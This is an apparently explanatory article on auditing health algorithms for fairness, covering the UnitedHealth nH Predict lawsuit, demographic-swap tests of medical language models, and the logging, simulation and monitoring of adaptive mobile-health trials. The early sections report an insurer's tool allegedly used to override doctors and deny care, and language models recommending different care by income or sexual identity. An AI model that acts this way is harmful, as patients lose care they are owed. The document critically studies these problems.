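Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance within the US public programme for older people. When a member leaves hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre, the plan decides how long to keep paying. UnitedHealth, which owns one such insurer, also owns naviHealth, whose tool nH Predict projects how many days of care a patient will need. In November 2023 the families of two members who had died sued UnitedHealth over the tool.

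The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool to override doctors and wrongly deny care. It followed an investigation by the news outlet STAT, which reported that managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. Such a projection is at best a good average for similar patients, and some will need much longer, perhaps because they live alone or a wound heals slowly. If managers applied the target to each patient, it would have left almost no room for these differences.

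UnitedHealthcare rejects the accusations. According to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, the company says that medical directors make all coverage decisions under Medicare's criteria and that staff use the tool only to suggest what care a patient should get.

The courts have so far ruled on which claims may proceed and what evidence UnitedHealth must disclose, but they have not decided whether the tool caused wrongful denials.

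- In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but kept two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move*). The judge reasoned that a court could resolve these from the insurance documents alone, so the case could end without any finding on how accurate the predictions are.
- In March 2026 a magistrate judge largely sided with the families and ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents (Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial*).
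- In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a new defence against the claim that members had overpaid for their insurance. The families' reply, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), was that the request came more than a year late.

Two June 2026 reports from the health department's inspector general found that UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS Health denied requests for several kinds of post-hospital care more often than other insurers. Both reports flagged naviHealth's role in such decisions, according to Becker's *Judge dismisses UnitedHealth’s defamation lawsuit against the Guardian*. The findings concern denial rates, which can be high for reasons other than an algorithm.

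The dispute is also about harm to older patients in general. Learning whether the predictions are worse for one ethnic group, or for people with no one to help them at home, would require comparing the days of care projected with the days patients needed in each group. The documents UnitedHealth has to produce might make this comparison possible.

### Changing only the patient's identity

Language models give medical advice in words, so an auditor often has no score to compare with an outcome. Researchers instead give a model the same case several times and change only the patient's stated identity, which comes close to a direct test of counterfactual fairness. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) tested eight models this way, using three sets of standardised patient descriptions.

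A far larger test appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, by the team behind the preprint by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*. It worked like this:

1. The team took 1,000 emergency department cases.
2. It wrote each case with 32 different patient backgrounds and left the medical facts alone.
3. It gave all the versions to nine language models, which produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, or about six for each combination of model, case and background.
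4. It compared the recommendations for the same case across backgrounds.

Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* reports that all of the models tested could recommend different care for the same condition because of the patient's background. The models were more likely to recommend an advanced scan for patients described as having a high income. In some cases with patients described as LGBTQIA+, they recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as clinically indicated.

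Some differences of this kind are defensible. A homeless patient may need to stay in hospital longer because there is nowhere clean to recover. But income does not affect whether a head injury needs a scan, and an unneeded psychiatric referral can be insulting and a waste of time.

These tests examined models rather than deployed products, and no patient received the advice. The effect could be smaller in practice, because a doctor might ignore a bad recommendation or a product's instructions might prevent it. It could also be larger, because real patients reveal their background in many ways besides a label.

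The nine models also all date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since replaced most models of that generation, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026. The test would be easy to repeat, and a hospital would learn more from running a few hundred of its own cases through the exact language model product it plans to use than from any published average.

### What carries over to algorithms that keep learning

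A badly chosen target does the same damage in an adaptive programme. An algorithm rewarded for five-year survival would keep favouring older patients however much data it collected. The clinic's software had a similar fault because it counted the clinic's costs but ignored which patients had to wait. An adaptive scheduler with the same objective would probably double-book the same patients.

Unequal data also cause problems for adaptive algorithms. Errors in pulse oximeter readings affect an algorithm's decisions just as they affect a nurse's. If a model works badly in hospitals with sicker patients, nightly updates alone are no reason to expect it to improve.

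Auditing is much harder to transfer to adaptive algorithms. Anyone with an old blood test can redo the kidney calculation without the race term and work out when a patient's waiting time should have begun. This made it possible to credit patients with years of waiting time. An audit of a fixed formula also stays valid for a while, until operators update the formula or move it to a new hospital.

A MiWaves participant encounters about 30 versions of the policy in 30 days, so an audit in the first week describes rules no longer in use by the second. To check later whether the app had sent someone too few prompts, a team would need the policy from each day, the context data the algorithm received and the probability it calculated. For 104 patients at one transplant centre, a few missing laboratory results prevented a correction.

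## Measuring a gap from the algorithm's own records

MiWaves randomly decides whether to send each prompt. If the team saves the probability used for each decision, it can later estimate how much the prompts helped each group, even though the policy changed every night. Without those probabilities, the team may never be able to make that estimate.

### What to save at each decision point

The record of each decision should contain:

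- the context exactly as the algorithm received it, including missing values;
- the probability of each action;
- the action, and whether it reached the person;
- the outcome, including health measures that are not part of the reward;
- the versions of the policy and the software.

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) also recommends that teams save every policy update with the data used to produce it.

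The analyst has to use the context the algorithm received, because some data arrive late. Oralytics gets its brushing data only once the toothbrush is back in its dock, so the database may later contain sessions that the algorithm did not have when it decided. Recalculating the probability from the complete data can then give a different number from the one the lottery used.

Service breakdowns cause a similar problem. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues) reports that the Oralytics service went down on four days, affecting 23 or 24 people each time. Their phones then used the last schedule of prompts they had received. For those decisions, the correct probability is the one used to generate the old schedule.

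A team can test its log by feeding the saved contexts and model states back into the software and checking that the same decisions come out, as *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) suggests. The paper also warns that a programme that does its computing on a phone or watch may lack the storage for a full log.

In the Oralytics trial, an engineering error spoiled the records of 7 of the 79 participants. A minority group making up 10% of participants would have had about eight members, so the same error could have removed nearly all of that group's data.

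### Estimating the benefit for each group

Let A be 1 if the algorithm sent a prompt and 0 if it did not, R the outcome, and π the probability of a prompt at that moment. The estimated benefit of a prompt for group g is

the mean, over all of g's decisions, of A·R/π − (1−A)·R/(1−π)

Dividing by the probability corrects for the algorithm choosing some options more often than others. If it sends prompts 75% of the time in some context, moments without a prompt are less common, so each of them counts four times (1/0.25), while each moment with a prompt counts 1.33 times (1/0.75).

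Here are six invented records from group B, scored like the MiWaves reward:

| Context | π | Prompt sent | R | Term in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 0.75 | Yes | 3 | +4 |
| Engaged | 0.75 | Yes | 3 | +4 |
| Engaged | 0.75 | Yes | 3 | +4 |
| Engaged | 0.75 | No | 3 | −12 |
| Not engaged | 0.50 | Yes | 1 | +2 |
| Not engaged | 0.50 | No | 1 | −2 |

The terms add up to zero, so the estimated benefit is zero. This is correct because the outcome depends only on whether the person was engaged. Simply comparing the average outcomes, 2.5 with a prompt and 2.0 without, would make prompts look useful when they aren't, because the algorithm sent more of them to people who were doing well anyway. The analyst repeats the calculation for group A, and the difference between the two results is the benefit gap.

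With so few records, the estimate depends heavily on chance. If the fourth record had also been assigned a prompt in the lottery, the estimate would have been +2.67, even though prompts had no effect. Analysts can reduce this noise by first subtracting from each outcome the value they would expect in that context, based on other data. In the example, the expected value is 3 for engaged people and 1 for the others, so every term becomes zero however the lottery turns out.

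The formula works only if both actions had a real chance of being chosen. MiWaves keeps the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, so no outcome counts more than five times. If the upper limit were 0.95, an outcome without a prompt could count 20 times, and a single unusual evening could dominate a small group's result. SAHELI ranks women instead of choosing them at random, so the formula can't measure its benefit.

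The estimate also describes the effect of one more prompt on people who have already had many. If a programme has sent a group so many prompts that its members have tired of them, the group's estimated benefit will be small, even if they would have responded well to fewer.

### Four different questions

The same log can answer several questions about fairness, and the answers may conflict. Suppose group A makes up 90% of participants and group B 10%, and the algorithm has a single estimate for everyone:

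| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision points with a prompt | 80% | 80% |
| True effect of a prompt on the outcome | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| Effect the model predicts | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| Average outcome | 1.66 | 1.90 |

Both groups got the same number of prompts, so there is no allocation gap. The best way to check this is to average each group's logged probabilities, since the number of prompts sent also depends on chance.

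*Who benefited?* Only group A did. Group B got just as many interruptions for nothing.

Group A ended up with worse outcomes because it started from a lower level. Without prompts, it would have averaged 1.50, which is 0.40 below the other group. The programme narrowed that difference to 0.24, so someone who gives priority to the worst off might approve of it.

The model's predictions are almost right for group A and badly wrong for group B. The analyst can see this by comparing the model's average prediction for each group with that group's weighted estimate.

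An auditor would pass this algorithm after checking only the prompts and, if the aim was equal benefit, would worry about the wrong group after checking only the outcomes. Answering the four questions would not establish whether the algorithm is counterfactually fair, because that also requires a model of how a person's data would have differed if they had belonged to another group.

### How much data a comparison needs

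In the night-worker example, detecting an average effect of 0.10 at even odds took about 785 independent decisions. Under the same assumptions, detecting a *difference* of 0.10 between the effects in two groups takes many more. If one group supplies a share q of the decisions, the total needed is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / (0.10² × 0.5 × 0.5 × q × (1 − q))

This is about 3,100 for two groups of equal size and about 8,700 for groups of 90% and 10%.

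Decisions about the same person are not independent evidence about a group, so MiWaves' 7,320 decision points, 60 per participant, fall further short of what is needed than the total suggests. Some people respond well to prompts and others badly, so 60 decisions about one woman reveal much more about her than about women in general.

Suppose that, within each group, people's individual effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.15. With k decisions per person, the required number in this example rises by a factor of

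1 + k × 0.15²

With 60 decisions per person, the factor is 2.35. Detecting the average effect then takes about 1,850 decisions, or 31 people. Detecting the gap takes about 20,500 decisions, or 340 people, 34 of them from the minority. A longer trial could detect the gap with fewer people, but it would still need about 200 even with unlimited decisions per person.

Under these assumptions, a trial the size of MiWaves could reliably detect a gap between the effects in the two groups only if it were about 0.17 or more. Even if the estimated gap were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.12 to +0.12. Zhao warns that such a noisy result is not evidence of equal effects. A team that wants to claim equality should decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate, and make the claim only if the whole interval lies within that limit.

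Small studies may have too little data to detect a difference even without splitting people into groups. *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) used data from the 37 people in the first HeartSteps study to estimate what would happen if the app based its suggestions on a person's location. The estimated step count in the half hour after a decision was about 22% higher than with no suggestions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

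### Testing whether the algorithm learned anything

A chart of an algorithm's estimates for one person can look like clear evidence of learning when the pattern is only chance. The algorithm randomizes its choices, learns from a few lucky results, and then acts on them.

Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*, developed a test for this and applied it to a later HeartSteps trial, in which the algorithm learned separately for each person. It works as follows:

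1. For each person, calculate the share of days on which the algorithm expected a suggestion to help. If this is at least 90% or at most 10%, the person counts as someone for whom the algorithm seems to have learned a clear preference.
2. Build a simulated copy of each person from their own contexts and step counts, but remove any effect of suggestions.
3. Run the algorithm on the copies, with new lotteries, and repeat this 500 times.
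4. Compare the number of apparent preferences in the trial with the numbers in the reruns.

The algorithm showed an apparent preference about whether to send suggestions for 18 of the 63 people with enough reliable data. About 20% of the reruns, in which suggestions had no effect, produced at least as many preferences, so the total alone proves little. However, the algorithm favoured sending suggestions to 17 of the 18, and none of the reruns produced that many preferences for sending. The researchers also examined the 18 people individually and found that 13 had patterns that chance was unlikely to explain.

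For 4 of 43 people, the algorithm seemed to treat moments of low and high engagement with the app differently. The reruns typically produced more such cases than the trial did, so these four were not good evidence of a real difference. An auditor who saw only those four charts might have accused the algorithm of discriminating by engagement, which can be related to income or free time.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 16 situations in Oralytics and highlighted three. The algorithm had apparently learned that prompts help in the evening when someone has been brushing badly, has had few prompts and has not opened the app. It had also learned that they don't help in the morning when someone brushes almost ideally and uses the app. The test supported both findings. The third, that prompts help in the morning when someone has been brushing badly, looked convincing on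 a chart but was probably due to chance.

Neither study tested differences between demographic groups, but the method would suit that purpose. To examine an apparent gap between men and women, a team could rerun the algorithm on simulated people whose response does not depend on sex. The result would depend on how realistic the simulation is, and the HeartSteps simulation used the same simple model of rewards as the algorithm. The test can show whether the algorithm learned a real difference, but it cannot show whether people were treated equally, because even a gap that arose by chance leaves one group with fewer useful prompts.

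### Why ordinary margins of error can fail

With some algorithms, chance gaps persist even in a very large trial. Suppose prompts have no effect in either of two groups, and the algorithm estimates the effect separately for each. After a first round in which each person has an even chance of a prompt, the ratio of each estimate to its standard error follows the same bell curve whether the round had a hundred people or a million. Thompson sampling turns that ratio into a probability of a prompt, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In a quarter of such trials, the two groups' probabilities will differ by more than 50 percentage points.

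This can make identical trials produce contradictory results. In *Replicable Bandits for Digital Health Interventions*, Zhang, Closser and colleagues (2024) studied an algorithm that usually takes whichever action looks best. Both the algorithm and the analysis used a slightly too simple model, which is normal in digital health. They proved that the estimated effect would be positive in some trials and negative in others, however many people took part. In simulations, the results varied about as much with a million participants as with 100,000. The remedy is an algorithm whose probabilities change smoothly as the estimates change. Oralytics uses a smooth curve for this reason, and MiWaves also has one.

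Simple averages can also mislead. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and an algorithm tries it once, then once more only if the first try succeeded. The recorded success rate is 0 in half of cases and averages 0.75 in the other half, so overall it averages 0.375 instead of 0.5. The average is too low because the algorithm collects more data after a lucky start but not after an unlucky one. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) calculates this bias for a common family of algorithms that do not randomise. The bias is worst when two actions are equally good, and can then be about as large as the standard error.

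The weighted estimate avoids this bias because it uses the known probabilities. Its margin of error can still be wrong because even an unbiased estimate's variance may depend on the path the algorithm happened to take, as *Adaptive Inference for Functionals of M-Estimands* (Leiner, Bibaut and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Pooling also means that participants' records may not be independent, because one person's response can change what the algorithm sends to everyone else. Ordinary formulas treat the records as independent anyway. In *Statistical Inference After Adaptive Sampling for Longitudinal Data*, Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2022) simulated such trials and checked how often a 95% confidence interval contained the right value. The usual intervals contained it in up to 94% of trials when the algorithm adapted only gently, but in as few as 46% when it adapted most strongly. The 46% came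 from trials with 500 people, not 50. A corrected formula brought the figure to between 91% and 97% in every setting.

An auditor who used the ordinary formula could therefore report a gap between groups that is only noise. Besides the corrected formula, *Adaptive Off-Policy Inference for M-Estimators Under Model Misspecification* (2025) lists limiting the probabilities and reweighting the data as typical remedies. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) builds a simulator from the data to construct the intervals. In tests that included data based on a Ugandan trial of payments for answering phone surveys, this method worked where standard methods often gave intervals that were too narrow. According to *Avoiding the Price of Adaptivity* (2025), ordinary intervals can still be valid if the algorithm is "stable", meaning roughly that the mix of data it collects becomes predictable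 as the trial grows. It makes sense to check for stability before the trial, when the team can still change the algorithm.

### When nobody recorded who belongs to which group

All these comparisons require knowing which group each participant belongs to, and many programmes don't have this information. The most accurate way to get it is usually to ask people when they enrol, explaining why and storing the answers where the algorithm can't use them. Some will decline, perhaps because they have experienced discrimination. The team can treat them as a separate group and check whether they got fewer prompts or benefited less than other participants.

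Linking the log to medical records or census data avoids having to question people directly, but it needs a legal basis and usually consent. Records may be wrong or missing, and a neighbourhood's average income is weak evidence of a particular household's income.

The third option is to infer the group from names, addresses or behaviour. Suppose a method correctly identifies 80% of a minority that makes up 10% of participants, but wrongly assigns 10% of the majority to it. Only 47% of the people labelled as minority will then belong to the minority. If a prompt adds 0.10 points for the majority and nothing for the minority, the measured gap will be 0.045 instead of 0.10, and detecting it will take about 28,000 independent decisions instead of 8,700.

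If the errors are random, as in this example, the gap will look too small. A team can correct for this by asking a sample of participants which group they belong to and measuring how often the method is wrong. But errors may not be random. A method based on addresses mostly finds members of a minority who live in neighbourhoods where that minority is concentrated. If those neighbourhoods are also poorer, the measured gap will partly reflect poverty and could be larger than the true one.

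Some checks need no labels. Trella, Zhang and colleagues simulated Oralytics with one model for everybody and with a separate model for each person. The 25th percentile of participants' average brushing quality was about 43 seconds in both cases, so sharing a model did not seem to hurt people who brushed badly. Such a check can show that an algorithm serves some people poorly, but it can't show what kind of people they are.

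### Overlapping groups and false alarms

Checking one characteristic at a time can miss a gap. Suppose a prompt adds 0.20 points for young women and older men but nothing for young men and older women, and the four groups are the same size. The average effect is then 0.10 for women, men, younger people and older people alike, so separate checks by sex and by age would show no gap.

Checking every combination of characteristics is seldom possible. Ling and Ziani (2026), in *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups*, point out that G overlapping groups can produce up to 2^G combinations. Five yes-or-no characteristics give 32, so a trial the size of MiWaves would have an average of fewer than four people in each. In tests with ratings of books and board games, learning separately for every combination worked better when the combinations within a group had different tastes, while sharing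 data across groups could work better when their tastes were similar. Health programmes face the same trade-off, usually with much less data.

More comparisons also mean more false alarms. A team that asks the four questions above about five characteristics makes 20 comparisons. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm rises from the 19% calculated for StayWell's four tests to 64%. Repeating the checks every week during a trial would produce still more false alarms.

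The standard precaution is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025 here. But this raises the number of independent decisions needed from 8,700 to about 16,600, so a small programme would miss even more of the real gaps. Usually, a better approach is to name one or two comparisons before the trial where harm is most plausible, such as those involving groups for whom a sensor is known to be less accurate. The team can then test any striking results from the other comparisons on new data.

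## Tests before launch and monitoring during use

Most comparisons between groups need more data than a trial has before it ends, and by then it is too late for a correction to help its participants. A team can find some problems earlier by testing the algorithm on simulated people before launch and monitoring it while it runs.

Testing an algorithm beforehand is especially important in a clinical trial, because changing it midway can undermine the results. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore call design decisions a "one-way door" in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, guidelines they wrote while designing the toothbrushing app Oralytics.

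### Building simulated users

The Oralytics team proceeded like this:

1. It took the records of 32 people whose brushing an earlier study had followed for 28 days. In about 40% of the possible sessions, people had not brushed at all.
2. It fitted a separate model to each person, which predicts brushing time from such things as the time of day and recent brushing. A single model for everybody had produced simulated people who were too much alike.
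3. It added an assumed effect of messages, because the earlier study had sent none. In some versions of the simulation a message had the same effect on everyone, and in others the effect varied from person to person. Habits either stayed stable or changed over time, which made four versions in all.
4. For each simulated trial, it drew 72 users at random from the 32 models, so most of the real people appeared more than once.

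The team then ran six candidate algorithms 100 times in each version. Three candidates used a simple model of brushing time, and three used a more complex one designed for the many skipped sessions. With each model, the algorithm learned from every user separately, from groups of four, or from all 72 users together. The team compared the average brushing time and the 25th percentile, the level that the worst-brushing quarter of users fell below. These are the results, in seconds, when habits were stable and people responded differently to messages:

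| Users who share data | Simple model, average | Simple model, 25th percentile | Complex model, average | Complex model, 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 65.6 | 100.0 | 67.9 |
| Groups of four | 99.8 | 68.0 | 100.5 | 68.9 |
| All 72 | 101.3 | 69.8 | 100.8 | 69.4 |

The simple model with fully shared data also performed best in the other three versions, by both measures. The team had expected the complex model to do so, but it probably had too many parameters for so little data.

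Sharing data thus helped the worst-off quarter as well as the average user, but Trella and colleagues suspect their simulated populations were not varied enough. They expect learning separately for each user to work best when users differ greatly and each supplies plenty of data. They left simulating users who differ by age or gender to future work.

The 25th percentile can also miss a group that the algorithm harms, because it measures how well people brush, not how much they gain from messages. Suppose seven of the 72 users brush well but brush a little less after each message. They would lose out without falling into the bottom quarter. A simulation allows a better measure because the team can run each simulated person twice, once with the algorithm and once without any messages, which is impossible with a real person. The team can then compare the average gain in each group.

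### Keeping records and updating the simulation

The designers of DIAMANTE, the walking trial, also published guidelines in *Adaptive learning algorithms to optimize mobile applications for behavioral health* (Figueroa, Aguilera and colleagues, 2021). They recorded their design process for a year and a half and identified nine challenges under three themes: choosing the model, including its context and reward; handling missing or wrong data in real time; and weighing the algorithm's performance against what works in practice. They ask researchers to document and evaluate such decisions before and during the programme. An auditor who later finds a gap could learn why the team chose a particular reward or left out a fact about people.

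A simulation that a team builds once will go out of date. In their proposal for "digital twins", Gazi and colleagues want teams to update the simulation with new data after each deployment and use it to design the next one. They describe five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of what is likely to affect what in the coming deployment.
2. Gather the most relevant earlier data.
3. Deal with mismatches between those data and the deployment.
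4. Build a basic simulation.
5. Make variants of it that test the assumptions.

The mismatches can be large, as they were for the walking app HeartSteps. The first version's data came from Michigan, while the second version was for people with high blood pressure in Seattle. The original activity tracker was no longer available, and the first study had not measured app engagement, which the new algorithm was going to use.

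Gazi and colleagues advise teams to compare the earlier participants with the target population and look for groups that are over- or underrepresented. They also advise against removing people who lost interest or supplied little data. The next deployment will include such people, and they may have the most to gain from a well-designed algorithm. But only data from that deployment can truly validate a simulation, and those data arrive too late to redesign the algorithm for it. The proposal draws mainly on the team's own projects, and no one has tested whether each step improves the result.

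### Simulating a gap between groups

A team can test how an algorithm would treat a group that responds differently by including such a group in the simulation. For example, the team could simulate night workers for whom prompts are harmful, run each candidate algorithm, and record how long it keeps prompting them.

A simulation can also include missing data, since an algorithm may prompt a group less often because it has less data on that group. In the earlier example of two groups that respond identically, after 100 decisions Thompson sampling typically prompted the minority 84% of the time. If half of the minority's outcomes were missing, the figure would be 76%.

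Trella and colleagues explain that Oralytics got reliable data on brushing quality only if people kept the toothbrush's dock plugged in and brushed within a few feet of it, which is difficult in a shared bathroom. People in crowded homes would probably have lost more data. A simulation could test the effect by deleting more sessions for some users than for others.

In both tests, the team decides how the groups differ. The simulations can show how an algorithm would perform given a certain difference, but not whether that difference exists. If the Oralytics team had assumed that messages work equally well for men and women, no number of runs would have shown that assumption to be wrong.

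Small samples make this worse. A random sample of 32 people has a 19% chance of including no one from a minority that makes up 5% of the population. If it includes only one, every simulated member of that minority will be a copy of that person. Gazi and colleagues suggest adding simulations in which missing groups behave as experts expect, and making simulated people more varied than those in the data. These precautions are sensible, but they still depend on someone anticipating which differences matter.

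A small pilot with real people can come next. According to Trella and colleagues, Oralytics had one with 10 participants. Ten people are enough to find software faults but far too few to compare groups.

### Red, yellow and green faults

Once the algorithm is running, the team needs to know quickly when something goes wrong. *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* describes the system used in two trials: Oralytics, with 79 people for 70 days each, and MiWaves, with 122 people for 30 days each. It sorts faults by severity:

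- Red faults harm participants' experience or make the data less useful for research. An algorithm that sends someone far too many prompts is an example. The developers should get an automatic email and act immediately.
- Yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or from personalising its choices, for instance because it can't obtain the current context. They also trigger an email but are less urgent.
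- Green faults need documenting so that analysts can allow for them later. The record gives the time, the people and decisions affected, and the repair.

Yellow faults can wait because a fallback procedure, fixed in advance, takes over when the algorithm fails. In MiWaves, if the algorithm could not choose, other software sent a prompt with probability 0.5. If the daily update failed, the algorithm kept using its last policy.

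Oralytics needed more elaborate fallbacks because separate teams had built its parts. Every morning the algorithm prepared a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days. It used the person's current context for the first day. For the rest of the first two weeks, it used the latest brushing data and assumed that the person had not opened the app. After that, it gave every prompt a probability of 0.5. If a phone could not get a new schedule, it followed the last one it had. If the algorithm could not prepare a schedule, every prompt had a probability of 0.5. The algorithm stored malformed data but left them out of its updates.

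With a probability of 0.5, people still get some prompts, and analysts can still use those decisions because the probability is known. But the fallbacks can affect groups differently. A phone received a fresh schedule only when its owner opened the app, so someone who didn't open it for three weeks would get prompts with a probability of 0.5, however well they brushed. If people with less time or mobile data open the app less often, their support will be less personalised.

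### What the monitoring caught

| Trial | Fault | Severity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The algorithm crashed on two occasions | Yellow | Phones used their saved schedules until developers restarted it |
| Oralytics | The algorithm lost its database connection on three occasions | Yellow | Affected people got prompts at even odds |
| Oralytics | App-use data were missing for one person and malformed for another | Yellow | The algorithm left these data out of its updates |
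| Oralytics | Some phones received blank schedules | Green | Developers fixed the fault the next business day |
| MiWaves | Low memory crashed the system twice | Red | The team added memory and an automatic warning, which later went off once |
| MiWaves | Some people got choices meant for others | Yellow | Developers fixed the fault within a day |
| MiWaves | Data were missing when someone changed time zone and missed a check-in | Yellow | The algorithm left these decisions out of its updates |

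Staff had removed some fraudulent participants from MiWaves, but the algorithm did not receive this information and was still using the old list on the first day.

The blank schedules in Oralytics count as green because the algorithm had worked correctly and other software had failed to wait for its output. The affected participants still got no prompts. Staff discovered the problem when they saw that only a few participants had prompts scheduled. A team should therefore monitor what reaches people as well as what the algorithm chooses. This monitoring might also have caught StayWell's coding error.

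The time-zone fault affected fewer than 3% of decision points, so the MiWaves team reasonably decided not to repair it during the trial. But a fault that is rare overall can still affect one group often. If all the missing data had come from a tenth of the participants, that group could have lost almost 30% of its data.

### What the checks leave out

The full lists of checks contain no comparison between demographic groups. Oralytics had nine checks, three of them for red faults: a person had received no prompts for seven days, a person had received a prompt at every decision point for seven days, or the software had failed to save someone's data. The other six were for failed data requests, malformed data and failed updates.

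MiWaves began with five red checks. One would raise an alarm if more than 80% of participants got a prompt at the same decision point, and another if more than 80% got none. Two more applied the same limits to a single participant's decision points over seven days, and the fifth checked for probabilities below 0.2 or above 0.8. Another 66 error codes covered technical faults such as invalid dates and failed logins.

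*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* reports that neither trial detected too many or too few prompts. This is surprising for MiWaves, because even if a fair coin had decided every prompt, 122 people over four weeks should have set off about six of the seven-day alarms by chance. The checks may not have worked exactly as described, or the team may not have counted chance alarms as faults.

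The algorithms' databases did not record age, sex or ethnicity either, so comparing groups would have required linking the databases to other trial records. In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella and colleagues leave the question of whether prompts work differently by age or gender to analysis after the trial. Waiting is defensible for the benefit of prompts, which small trials cannot measure precisely, but not for simpler quantities such as the number of prompts each group gets.

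The framework protects people against an algorithm that has stopped working as designed, but offers little protection if the design itself serves a group badly. Suppose an algorithm prompts women at 60% of decision points and men at 40%. The average is 50% and every probability is within its limits. At most, the checks would flag a few individuals, and nobody would have a reason to check whether most of those individuals were women.

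The lists also leave out some harms unrelated to prompts. Trella and colleagues mention that an algorithm could drain a phone's battery or fill its storage. This would presumably be worse for people with old phones, but neither trial checked for it.

### Adding a check for groups

A team could add group checks to the same dashboard. Each check needs a quantity, a threshold, a schedule, a person responsible and an action. The following plan is invented, and the thresholds would depend on the programme:

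| Quantity to compare | Threshold | Schedule | Person responsible | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of a prompt | A gap of 10 percentage points | Weekly | Trial statistician | Find the context variable or data fault behind the gap |
| Share of decisions with missing data or a fallback | One group has twice the share of another | Weekly | Lead engineer | Repair the data source and contact the people affected |
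| Share of people who delete the app | A sequential threshold | Weekly | Principal investigator | Switch to fixed odds and inform the safety board |
| Benefit of a prompt | The estimate shows harm in one group | Halfway and at the end | Independent statistician | Advise the safety board |

A team can detect an allocation gap much sooner than a benefit gap. Suppose people's average probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 0.15. In a trial the size of MiWaves, the estimated gap between two equal groups would have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points would be easy to detect. If one group made up only 10% of participants, the standard error would be about 5 points. Reliably detecting a modest benefit gap would take about 340 people under the assumptions in the previous section.

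The actions differ because a gap in prompts may be justified, as when an algorithm sends more reminders to people who brush their teeth poorly. Missing data are rarely justified, so the team can start repairs without debating what is fair.

### Late alarms and false alarms

A team that checks every week will notice a problem sooner than one that waits until the end, but it will also get more false alarms. Suppose 50 people from group A and 50 from group B join a programme each week, and the team counts how many delete the app within seven days. If the underlying deletion rate is 20% in both groups, any difference between the counts is due to chance. A single conventional test, which flags a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors, has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the team repeats the test every week for ten weeks, each time on all the data so far, the chance of at least one false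 alarm is 19%.

Sequential tests use stricter thresholds to account for these repeated checks. The last column of the table shows the week when the expected difference would first cross the threshold if 30% of group B and 20% of group A deleted the app.

| Rule | Threshold in standard errors | Chance of a false alarm in ten weeks | Week of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional test every week | 1.96 | 19% | 3 |
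| The same stricter threshold every week | 2.56 | 5% | 5 |
| Very strict at first, then looser | From 6.6 down to 2.1 | 5% | 6 |
| One test at the end | 1.96 | 5% | 10 |

Using the constant stricter threshold instead of the conventional test delays the alarm by two weeks. In that time, another 100 people from group B join, and about 10 more of them delete the app than would at group A's rate. Waiting until week 10 adds another 25 of these extra deletions.

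The choice of threshold should depend on how much harm a false alarm would do. If the team responds to an alarm by sending prompts at fixed odds for a week while it investigates, a false alarm does little harm, and a low threshold makes sense. If the team responds by ending the trial, it should require stronger evidence. It could also use two thresholds, a low one for investigating and a high one for stopping.

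No threshold can make up for a lack of data. If only 10 of the 100 people who join each week belong to group B, the constant stricter threshold will miss the same gap about half the time. Someone should also read the complaints from small groups and phone some of the people who have left.

### When success looks like failure

A monitor can also raise an alarm because a programme is working. In LowSalt4Life 2, the reward may fall once people have learned to choose low-salt food without the app. Suppose members of group A learn this by the second month and open the app on 20% of visits to shops and restaurants, down from 40%, while group B stays at 40%. A monitor that compared rewards would flag the programme as failing group A, even though only group B still needs help.

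Gonzalez and colleagues count a model as broken if the calculation fails to run or gives unreasonable estimates. In this example, the calculation would run and give reasonable estimates, so the trial's test would not flag the model as broken. They plan to examine after the trial whether opening the app was a suitable reward.

A team can find out sooner by occasionally measuring the outcome it cares about. Gonzalez and colleagues decided against asking people about their food choices after each visit because this would be too burdensome, and against laboratory tests because the algorithm needs a result soon after each decision. Neither objection applies to a monthly questionnaire or test that the team uses only for monitoring. If group A opens the app less but eats less salt, the programme has probably succeeded.

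The red checks can be wrong in the same way. Suppose someone in Oralytics brushes so well that the algorithm lowers the probability of a prompt to its minimum of 0.2. This person has a 4% chance of getting no prompts in a given week and, over ten weeks, a 36% chance of at least one week without prompts. Each such week would count as a red fault, even though the algorithm was working correctly.

### Safety boards and the power to pause

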